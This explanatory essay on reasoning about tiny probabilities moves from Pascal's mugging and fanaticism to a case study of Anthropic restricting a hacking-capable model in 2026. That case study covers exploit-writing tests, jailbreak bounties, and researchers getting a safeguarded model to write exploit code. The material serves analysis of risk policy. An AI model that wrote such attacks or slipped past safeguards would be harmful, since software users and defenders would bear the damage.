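The physicists and their critics disagreed about how far to trust a tiny probability of destroying the Earth, but both could multiply it by the number of people who would die. This multiplication causes trouble when the loss has no upper limit, because someone can ask for money to prevent a disaster and describe one large enough to make up for its low probability, however low that is. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal life is worth any sacrifice on Earth.

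### The mugger's offer

The name comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, without offering evidence, that if refused he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill more people than there are atoms in the universe. Hardly anyone would pay, yet a strict calculation of expected loss seems to require it.

Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal still refuses, because he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than a promise of 100.

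The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸, or 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up. Pascal believes in maximising expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

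The break-even probability is 1 in 10¹⁸, and Pascal's estimate is a hundred times higher, so he should pay. But the mugger chooses the stake after Pascal has committed to a probability, whereas the stake in a bank failure or a reactor accident depends on the bank or the reactor. If Pascal had said 1 in 10³⁰, the mugger would have promised 10³² days.

Pascal could have avoided this if he had kept lowering his estimate as the promises grew. If every tenfold increase made him more than ten times as doubtful, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more. Yudkowsky's post explains why a careful reasoner might not do this. In Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses half its probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, but very large numbers can have very short descriptions. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑3 is 27 and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6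 trillion. If the extra arrow takes eight bits, it makes the claim 256 times less probable but the stake 280 billion times larger. A third arrow makes the number a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and the stranger in Yudkowsky's post uses four arrows.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than pay the mugger. He worried more about an AI built to follow the formula, since it would have no such instinct, and he had no satisfactory rule to give it.

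Some readers replied that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. In that case paying doesn't reduce the expected loss, so it is worthless as a safeguard. This is a good reason to keep the five dollars, but only if the two chances are exactly equal. If paying makes the deaths even slightly less likely on balance, the stranger can make up for the small difference by threatening more deaths.

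### Doubting larger claims more

Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that Bostrom's mugger never answers Pascal's early remark that larger promises are less believable. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for this doubt in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If one person decides the fate of N others, hardly anyone can be in that position, so the chance that a given listener is should be no more than about 1 in N. Multiplying this chance by N deaths gives at most about one expected death, however large N is. If the listener also gives such a stranger only a one in a quadrillion chance of telling the truth, the expected loss is at most about a quadrillionth of a life, which is too small to justify paying five dollars.

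This answer makes some truths almost impossible to learn. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* (2025) notes that even seemingly persuasive evidence should then fail to convince. Suppose the stranger threatens 10¹⁰⁰ people and opens a door in the sky to prove his powers. If the listener is 10³⁰ times more likely to see this when he is honest than when he is lying, her estimate of the probability that he is honest rises from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁷⁰, and she still has to ignore him.

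The penalty is much less severe for threats to people now alive. A claim that one decision could kill all 8 billion of them starts at odds of 1 in 8 billion, and evidence a trillion times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false would raise the odds to 125 to 1 in its favour. Engineers can sometimes collect evidence that strong by combining many independent observations. Hanson's penalty therefore blocks the mugger's argument without making a real global danger impossible to prove, though it heavily penalises arguments that count vast numbers of future people.

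### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Doubt does not resolve the problem when the probabilities are known. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. This looks like an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by a thousandth.

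| Trades accepted | Years of life on the ticket | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Someone who accepts every trade will almost certainly die that night. There are three ways to respond.

- She can hold that the last ticket really is better than a certain year of life. Beckstead and Thomas call this view *reckless*. It is nearly the same as fanaticism.
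- She can refuse one of the trades. She must then hold that, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability, which they call *timid*.
- She can say that every ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. Her preferences are then *intransitive*.

No theory can avoid all three. If every trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, then the last ticket is better than the first. The exact numbers don't matter, because the devil can choose smaller cuts in probability or larger prizes.

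Few people defend intransitive preferences, since it is hard to see how a series of improvements could leave someone no better off. A person with such preferences could also pay a small fee for each trade and then another to get her first ticket back. Timidity looks more reasonable, because many people would be content with a few thousand years of life. But Francis points out in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, that the tickets could save other people's lives instead. Refusing a trade then means letting ten times as many people die to avoid a 0.1% cut in the chance of success.

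The argument also applies to losses. A planner who is reckless about losses would accept a certain disaster of any size to remove a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. Yudkowsky's stranger exploits this reasoning to get five dollars, and he could use it to get a country's whole health budget.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that one can also decline to choose: people may put decision theory aside when it gives bad results, as they did for most of history. That is sensible advice for someone facing the devil in Beckstead and Thomas's thought experiment. But a regulator who must justify her decisions to others would still need to explain when she puts the theory aside and what she uses instead.

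### Putting a cap on value

The usual way to be timid is to use a *bounded utility* function, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be. If Pascal values no future at more than a million happy days, the mugger's promise is worth at most 10⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶, or a ten-billionth of a day, so he keeps his wallet. The logarithm used earlier for money would not protect him, because it has no upper limit and the mugger could name a number with a large enough logarithm. Kosonen observes in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that a very high limit would not help much either, since choices below it could still look fanatical.

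A cap on value creates odd preferences near the limit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that 10 billion years of happy life is close to the most that anyone's life could be worth. A person faces a coin toss between 10 billion happy years and an hour of misery. She can raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ happy years by accepting one more second of misery if she loses. Under the cap, she should refuse, because the larger prize can be worth only slightly more.

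A limit on losses is more troubling for safety decisions. Suppose a planner scores a disaster that kills D billion people as D/(D + 1), so that no disaster scores more than 1. One billion deaths score 0.5 and eight billion score 0.89. She must choose between one billion certain deaths and a gamble with a 50% chance of eight billion deaths and a 50% chance of none. The gamble's expected score is 0.44, so she takes it, although it has four times as many expected deaths. The risk-averse planner of the first section gives large losses extra weight, but a cap gives them less weight and so favors gambles that risk the largest losses. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses especially implausible for this reason.

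The facts can also limit the possible loss. If a planner counts only people now alive, the largest loss is 8 billion lives. At $10 million per life, that is $8 × 10¹⁶, so preventing a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of it is worth $8. At that probability, Yudkowsky's stranger might get the five dollars he asks for, but he could not get more than $8.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolas Bernoulli, who described the coin game with the infinite expected payoff, proposed in 1714 treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 and called it *Nicolausian discounting*. A planner using it drops every outcome whose probability is below some cut-off, then maximises expected utility over the rest. With a cut-off of one in a million, Pascal can dismiss the mugger.

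According to *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022), Monton's defence is that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of bets, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a bet with a one in a quadrillion chance. The average can depend on outcomes that one person will almost certainly never see, as it did for the owner of the trading system that was a good bet every morning. Wilkinson replies that this argument is less persuasive for moral choices, because many people make them and the world as a whole gets something closer to the average.

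People already neglect small probabilities to some extent. *People neglect small probability events* describes an experiment in which people said what they would pay to play shortened versions of Bernoulli's game. Once the top prize exceeded 16 euros, adding larger prizes with probabilities below 1 in 16 made no difference to their offers. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. These habits show that neglecting small probabilities is natural, but not that it is wise, since few people would want a court or a regulator to ignore a 1% chance of error.

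A cut-off also makes a tiny change in probability decisive. In the devil's game, a cut-off of one in a million falls at the 13,809th trade. Before that trade the ticket counts at full value, and afterwards it counts for nothing, although its chance of winning has fallen by only a thousandth. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that a cut-off also erases all differences among the risks below it. Among such risks, a regulator would be indifferent between a 1 in 2 million risk and a 1 in 2 billion risk, and between a disaster that kills fifty people and one that kills five billion.

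The most serious practical difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Suppose a regulator ignores any chance of disaster below one in a million, and developers submit 5,000 AI tools, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a $50 billion loss. Every tool passes. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25%,

or about 1 in 400. The expected loss is $25,000 per tool and $125 million altogether. A fully effective $10,000 check on each tool would cost $50 million and be well worth buying, but the regulator has set the risk to zero and will not require it. If the chances are annual and the tools stay in use for 20 years, the chance of a disaster is almost 5%.

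A developer could also exploit the rule. A product with a 1 in 500,000 chance of disaster would fail, but the developer could split it into five tools, each with a 1 in 2.5 million chance, and all five would pass.

The regulator could apply the cut-off to the total risk instead, but she has to choose which total. The tools of one company, one country or one year might each fall below the cut-off even when the larger group is far above it. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on such cut-offs, makes the same point about looking both ways before crossing a road. The risk this averts is tiny on any one crossing but not over a lifetime. The author suggests taking a risk seriously if there is at least one reasonable way of dividing it up that puts its probability above one in a million. This rule would cover the 5,000 tools, though people would still argue over which divisions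 are reasonable.

More sophisticated versions of the cut-off discount only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, which stops someone from making an outcome disappear by describing it in finer detail. Beckstead and Thomas show that, even under these versions, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one life. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, adds that in some lotteries every outcome is improbable and none should be ignored. A defender of the cut-off then needs a procedure for deciding when improbable outcomes can be ignored without harm, and Cibinel argues that one kind of procedure brings back the fanatical verdicts.

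### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson would rather accept fanaticism than these consequences. He defines fanaticism as the view that for any sure gain v and any probability ε above zero, there is some gain V so large that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one life from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the malaria charity, but he doubts that intuitions about tiny probabilities deserve much trust.

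One of the main arguments for fanaticism does not assume that people should maximise expected value. Kosonen gives a version with ordinary numbers. Suppose someone can either create one happy life for certain or take a 0.2% chance of creating 999. A distant planet that she cannot affect has a 0.2% chance of having no happy lives and a 0.1% chance of having each number from 1 to 998. Suppose her gamble succeeds exactly when the planet has no happy lives. The table gives the probability of each total number of happy lives, counting those she creates and those on the planet.

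| Total happy lives | If she takes the safe option | If she gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Each number from 2 to 998 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The gamble differs from the other option only by moving a 0.1% chance from a total of 1 to a total of 999. Anyone who thinks more happy lives are better must prefer the gamble. If the distant planet is irrelevant to what she should do, she should also prefer the gamble when she considers only her own planet. The same construction works for any probability, however small, if the prize is large enough. To reject fanaticism, she has to let events she cannot affect, such as Wilkinson's example of what happened in ancient Egypt, change her decision.

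This argument is strong, but Kosonen shows that its premises are weaker than they look. When gambles have infinitely many possible outcomes, the general principle that distant places don't matter contradicts the principle that better chances of better outcomes are preferable. Defenders can keep a narrower version of the first principle that covers only unrelated gambles, but they need a reason for that restriction.

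Fanatics face problems of their own with infinite gambles. Suppose one of them owns a ticket for a version of Bernoulli's game in which the prizes are happy lives and each prize is one life larger than in the standard game. Her prize will be finite, and she values a new standard game above any finite prize. So once she knows her prize, she will pay $100 to swap it for a new standard game. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 in advance to prevent the swap, which means paying to keep something she already owns.

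The more immediate problem for safety policy is that a fanatical regulator is easy to manipulate. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that if he took such threats seriously, anyone could control him with a few unfounded claims about big enough numbers. A regulator who also adopted Hanson's penalty would be much harder to exploit, because the mugger could no longer gain by naming a bigger number. The dispute over what evidence a claim needs therefore matters more to a regulator than the choice between recklessness and timidity.

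### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists met a similar problem in climate policy. In 2009 Martin Weitzman of Harvard published what he called a "dismal theorem". He showed that, under certain conditions, the expected harm from climate change is infinite, and people today should be willing to give up an unlimited amount to secure a little more consumption in the future.

The theorem depends on how quickly probabilities fall as disasters get worse. Let C be the consumption left after a disaster, as a share of today's, and let utility be −1/C, a standard form for a strongly risk-averse society. Utility is −1 today and falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Each disaster in the table leaves a tenth as much consumption as the one above it. With a thin tail, each is a hundred times less likely than the last, and with a fat tail, only five times less likely. Each disaster's contribution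 to expected utility is its probability multiplied by its utility.

| Consumption left | Utility | Probability, thin tail | Contribution | Probability, fat tail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | −10 | 1% | −0.1 | 1% | −0.1 |
| 1/100 | −100 | 0.01% | −0.01 | 0.2% | −0.2 |
| 1/1,000 | −1,000 | 0.0001% | −0.001 | 0.04% | −0.4 |
| 1/10,000 | −10,000 | 0.000001% | −0.0001 | 0.008% | −0.8 |

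The contributions in the thin-tailed case add up to about −0.11, and almost all of that comes from the mildest disaster. In the fat-tailed case, as in the mugging, the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Each contribution is twice the one before, so the total has no limit and the least likely disasters contribute the most.

Weitzman argued that the probability distribution for global warming has a fat tail. Scientists have only limited data from which to estimate how much the Earth could warm if carbon dioxide doubles. Uncertainty about the range of possible values makes extreme warming more likely than a bell curve would suggest, and no finite amount of data removes that uncertainty entirely.

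Weitzman's key assumption is that utility has no floor. The Yale climate economist William Nordhaus replied that a society with such preferences would pay an unlimited amount to avoid even an infinitesimal chance of losing all consumption, which real societies do not do. He also argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, because the tail of the probability distribution may be thinner than Weitzman supposed, and people can still cut emissions if they learn that warming is worse than expected. But he agreed that the choice of distribution is important.

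Nordhaus's reply removes the infinite result, but a planner who adds a floor must still decide where to put it. If no disaster can count as worse than losing 99% of consumption, the total in the fat-tailed case is −0.35. If the floor is at 99.99%, the total is −1.7, about five times as large. The same change makes almost no difference in the thin-tailed case. Weitzman proposed a floor based on the value of a human life and acknowledged that the results depend heavily on it. The theorem therefore gives stronger support to the claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can be fragile than to the claim that society should spend everything it has on one danger.

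### Ordinary precautions against one-in-a-million risks

Most low-probability risks don't involve infinite losses or strangers who claim magic powers. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives aviation as an example. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners still have more than one engine, pilots train repeatedly for a failure that most of them will never experience, and nobody considers these precautions Pascalian.

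*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects to a similar argument about seat belts. People may wear them because of the risk over a lifetime of driving, which is nearer 1 in 100, rather than the one-in-a-million risk of a single trip. The objection also applies to airlines, which operate millions of flights a year. It is weaker against asteroid defence, because there is only one Earth and the probability of an impact large enough to kill everyone is about 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million per century. In a population of 8 billion, that is 8 to 80 expected deaths a year. Preventing them would be worth $80 million to $800 million a year at $10 million per life. Astronomers can justify a search for asteroids on these figures without counting future generations.

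A reader of the essay on small probabilities proposed that the real distinction is between a tiny probability with good evidence behind it, which can go into an ordinary calculation, and an invented one, which could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of the risk from an asteroid impact rest on craters, telescope surveys and a census of the people at risk, whereas Bostrom's mugger made up his number. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) criticizes the use of "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, builds a mugging out of existential risk itself, but whether warnings of extinction from AI are of this kind depends on how probable the danger is and how good the evidence for it is. A probability of one in a million is not enough reason to dismiss a danger, because people already buy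 insurance, write building codes and fit second engines to guard against risks of about that size.

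## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026 Anthropic built a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find flaws in widely used software and write attacks that exploit them, with little human help. Unlike Bostrom's mugger, who made up his figures, Anthropic had evidence from testing, in which the model found thousands of real flaws. But Anthropic had to decide who could use the model when nobody could say how likely criminals were to cause a disaster with it.

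### The decision of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

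Anthropic restricted the release to give defenders a head start. If attackers find a software flaw before the developer does, they can exploit it until users install a patch. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models before long, and perhaps to release them less cautiously. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

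Anthropic judged the model's catastrophic risks to be low, and said in the system card, the technical report that accompanied the announcement, that its safety policy for those risks did not require the restriction. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic restricted the release because of what the model did in hacking tests, and its announcement gave no probability of a severe attack.

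### The evidence of hacking ability

Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, try to turn flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*).

The researchers looked for new flaws by putting a program on an isolated machine, asking the model to find a security vulnerability in it, and running many copies of the model on different files. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash a machine running it. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model one evening for an attack and had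 a working one the next morning.

Outsiders could not check most of this at the time, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret. But the British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

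In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, since an attacker needs both. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Sceptics who had found the two models equal had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

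Epoch was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a very heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch thought the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms about flaws and assessed their severity more accurately.

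This doubt matters less for the release decision than it might seem. If earlier models could already find flaws, attackers using those models could too. Mythos Preview would mainly have added the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack, and Epoch is confident that the model was a large advance there. Epoch concluded that if such abilities became widely available, developers would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

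### Full release, restricted release or withholding

Anthropic could have sold the model to everyone, limited it to chosen defenders, or kept it to itself.

| | Full release | Restricted release | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential loss | Attacks on software that banks, hospitals and power grids share | The same at first, then smaller as partners fix flaws | The same, once a rival releases a similar model |
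| Probability of misuse | Rises at once, before most flaws have patches | Low while partners keep the model secure, then rises as rivals catch up | Lowest for this model, unchanged for rivals' models |
| Who bears the loss | Anyone who depends on vulnerable software | Mostly organisations without access | Everyone, including those who could have been partners |
| Benefit forgone | None | Ordinary uses such as programming and research | All uses, including repairs |

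Anthropic estimated that cybercrime might already cost the world around $500 billion a year. If full release had raised that by only 1% for six months, the extra loss would have been $2.5 billion. The argument for restriction therefore does not depend on a rare disaster, though one was possible. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people, which would be a correlated loss. Anthropic would have earned the revenue from a full release, while other people would have borne most of the damage.

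A maximin planner who considers rivals' models as well as Mythos Preview should prefer the restricted release to withholding, provided the partners can keep Mythos Preview out of criminals' hands. The worst case under withholding is an attack on software that nobody has repaired, which is worse than an attack on partly repaired software. She would choose withholding if she considered only Mythos Preview.

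How much the restricted release helps depends on how fast people can fix the flaws that are found. According to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 14%. Some patches were not due yet, because developers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

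### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why an irreversible decision should pass a stricter test than a reversible one. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. An owner who builds cannot get the land back if it turns out to be worth more undeveloped. Waiting keeps both options open, which is valuable whenever new information might change the decision. Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will take irreversible steps too readily.

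Suppose a tool would bring in $100 million a month for two years but has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would cause a $20 billion loss. Once released, it cannot be withdrawn. Releasing it today is worth $2 billion, which is $2.4 billion in revenue minus $400 million in expected loss. A planner who compares only releasing it today with never releasing it would therefore release it.

Now suppose a one-month test would show for certain whether the fault is there. Waiting for the result costs the first month's $100 million in revenue but avoids the expected loss of $400 million. If the test finds the fault, the remaining $2.3 billion in revenue is also lost, which at a 2% chance is an expected cost of $46 million. Waiting is therefore worth $254 million more than releasing at once. It would not be worthwhile if the chance of a fault were below about 0.6%, or if the test would catch fewer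 than 28% of faults.

The answer can change if the company can withdraw the tool later. It can release the tool, run the test at the same time, and withdraw the tool if the test finds the fault. If withdrawal after a month would still prevent 90% of the loss, the expected loss from releasing early is $40 million, less than the $100 million cost of waiting. Releasing at once is better whenever withdrawal would prevent more than three-quarters of the loss.

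Anthropic could have cut off access to Mythos Preview, but a hacking tool may do lasting damage quickly. An attacker who loses access still has the flaws the model found and the working attacks it wrote. If one evening's request was enough to get a working attack, an attacker could have collected many in a month. A competitor might also train its own model on Mythos Preview's answers (*distillation*). Withdrawing access might well have prevented less than three-quarters of the loss.

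No test, however long, could have shown whether releasing Mythos Preview was safe, because the danger depended on what attackers would do with it. Anthropic was waiting for patches and safeguards, which gradually reduce the potential loss.

### Rivals close behind

Competition can make waiting cost more than it saves. In the example of the $20 billion fault, suppose a rival is about to release a tool that would cause 80% of the loss anyway. Waiting then saves only $80 million on average and still costs $100 million. OpenAI's decision to hold back Voice Engine had the same weakness, because criminals could buy other voice-cloning tools.

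But even a short delay can be worthwhile if defenders use the time for repairs. Suppose releasing a hacking tool would cause an expected loss of $4 billion, and each month in which only defenders have it removes a tenth of the remaining loss. The first month saves $400 million, the second $360 million and the third $324 million. If each month of restriction costs $100 million in lost benefits, the savings exceed the cost for 14 months. If a rival releases an equivalent after three months, there is no reason to keep restricting the tool, but the delay has saved about $1.1 billion at a cost of $300 million.

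Anthropic had predicted that other companies would need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) questioned this after only four weeks, because GPT-5.5 was already close. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), outside tests suggested that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, was as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing attacks. But OpenAI also put strict limits on its public models and gave only vetted defenders access to less limited versions, so its progress did not end the defenders' head start.

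A freely downloadable model is a bigger problem because its developer cannot withdraw it. In August, about four months after Anthropic's announcement, the Chinese company Z.ai reported results for one such model, GLM-5.3. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models write attacks on real flaws, it trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai tested, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

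An incident in October showed how little time defenders can have to fix a flaw before attackers exploit it. In *The Hackening*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) described how several people using GPT-5.6 Sol found critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. One security team that had heard only that something was coming found the same problem in one night with a basic request to a leading model. The maintainers planned to release a fix on 21 October, but Amazon reported that attackers were already exploiting the problem on 17 October. It is unclear whether those attackers used AI.

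### Fable 5, with safeguards

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said that its safeguards were now robust enough. Anthropic did not explain in either announcement what had changed, though final test results may have arrived during that week.

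The main safeguard is a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. When a classifier detects such a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious and expected them to be triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most users therefore got nearly all the benefit of a full release, but many biologists and security workers lost the model's help with legitimate work. Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards.

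Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for finding a "universal jailbreak", a way past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. They found none in over 1,000 hours, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate per hour of effort, the 3/n rule used earlier for tests without failures shows only that the rate is probably below one in 333 hours. Criminals could spend far more time than that. Anthropic thought people would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, but hoped the search would be slow and expensive enough for its monitoring to catch them before they did much harm.

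Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American official confirmed the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

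Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. If so, the shutdown prevented almost no loss, while customers went without the models for more than two weeks. But this account comes from the company whose product the government had stopped, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

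Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by every leading developer. No safeguard in use prevents every bypass, so a rule that one narrow bypass justifies a recall leaves out how likely serious harm is and how much the recall would reduce it. Still, the episode made one part of the value-of-waiting calculation more concrete by showing that Anthropic could withdraw a hosted model from all its customers almost at once.

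### Who got the head start

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the partners Anthropic named in April. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported soon afterwards that German banks were consulting authorities and security experts about the risks. A European bank without access faced much the same attackers as JPMorganChase but could not use the model to check its own code.

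The bank did get some protection from the partners' work, because a repair to Windows or Linux reaches everyone who installs it, but this doesn't protect software that the bank wrote itself. Attackers can also study a patch to learn where the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into working attacks, so organisations that are slow to install patches may end up worse off once attackers have similar models.

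Wider access also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has an independent 0.1% chance of letting the model reach people who would misuse it, the chance of at least one leak is 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and almost 100% with 10,000. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, but it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools. A restriction tight enough to prevent leaks therefore had to exclude most defenders.

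It is still debatable who should have had access first. Anthropic chose the partners, and most of those it named were large American companies. After the June shutdown, the US government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners on 30 June. European defenders therefore depended on the US government's decisions as well as Anthropic's. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security teams can apply. This is fairer to defenders without connections, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

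### Commercial motives and exaggerated danger

Some critics treat announcements like Anthropic's as advertising. Calling a model too dangerous to sell creates demand and suggests that the model is very good. Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5. Anthropic also may not have given up much revenue by restricting the release. When it launched Fable 5, it said it might not have the computing capacity to keep that model in ordinary subscriptions, so it might have struggled to serve Mythos Preview to the public in April.

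These are good reasons to discount what Anthropic says about its own model, and they make the outside tests more important. They do not show that the restriction was wrong, because a safeguard can do more good than harm and also profit the company that adopts it. But a company with such motives might keep a restriction too long or choose partners who are likely to become good customers.

The claim that Anthropic exaggerated the danger also has some support. Insurance Journal published *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), though one person quoted in it said that the model found more than its predecessors with less detailed instructions, making it easier for less skilled people to use. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had called too alarmist about the model, put the chance that people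 had overstated its abilities at "50/50".

At least with the invented figures above, the restriction would be a mistake only if the danger had been greatly exaggerated. If the expected loss from releasing the hacking tool were $2 billion instead of $4 billion, the first month of repairs would still save $200 million at a cost of $100 million, and the restriction would be worthwhile for 7 months instead of 14. A critic who thinks the danger was half what Anthropic believed should want an earlier general release, but Anthropic waited only two months. If the expected loss were below $1 billion, even the first month would cost more than it saved.

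### GPT-2 and caution in hindsight

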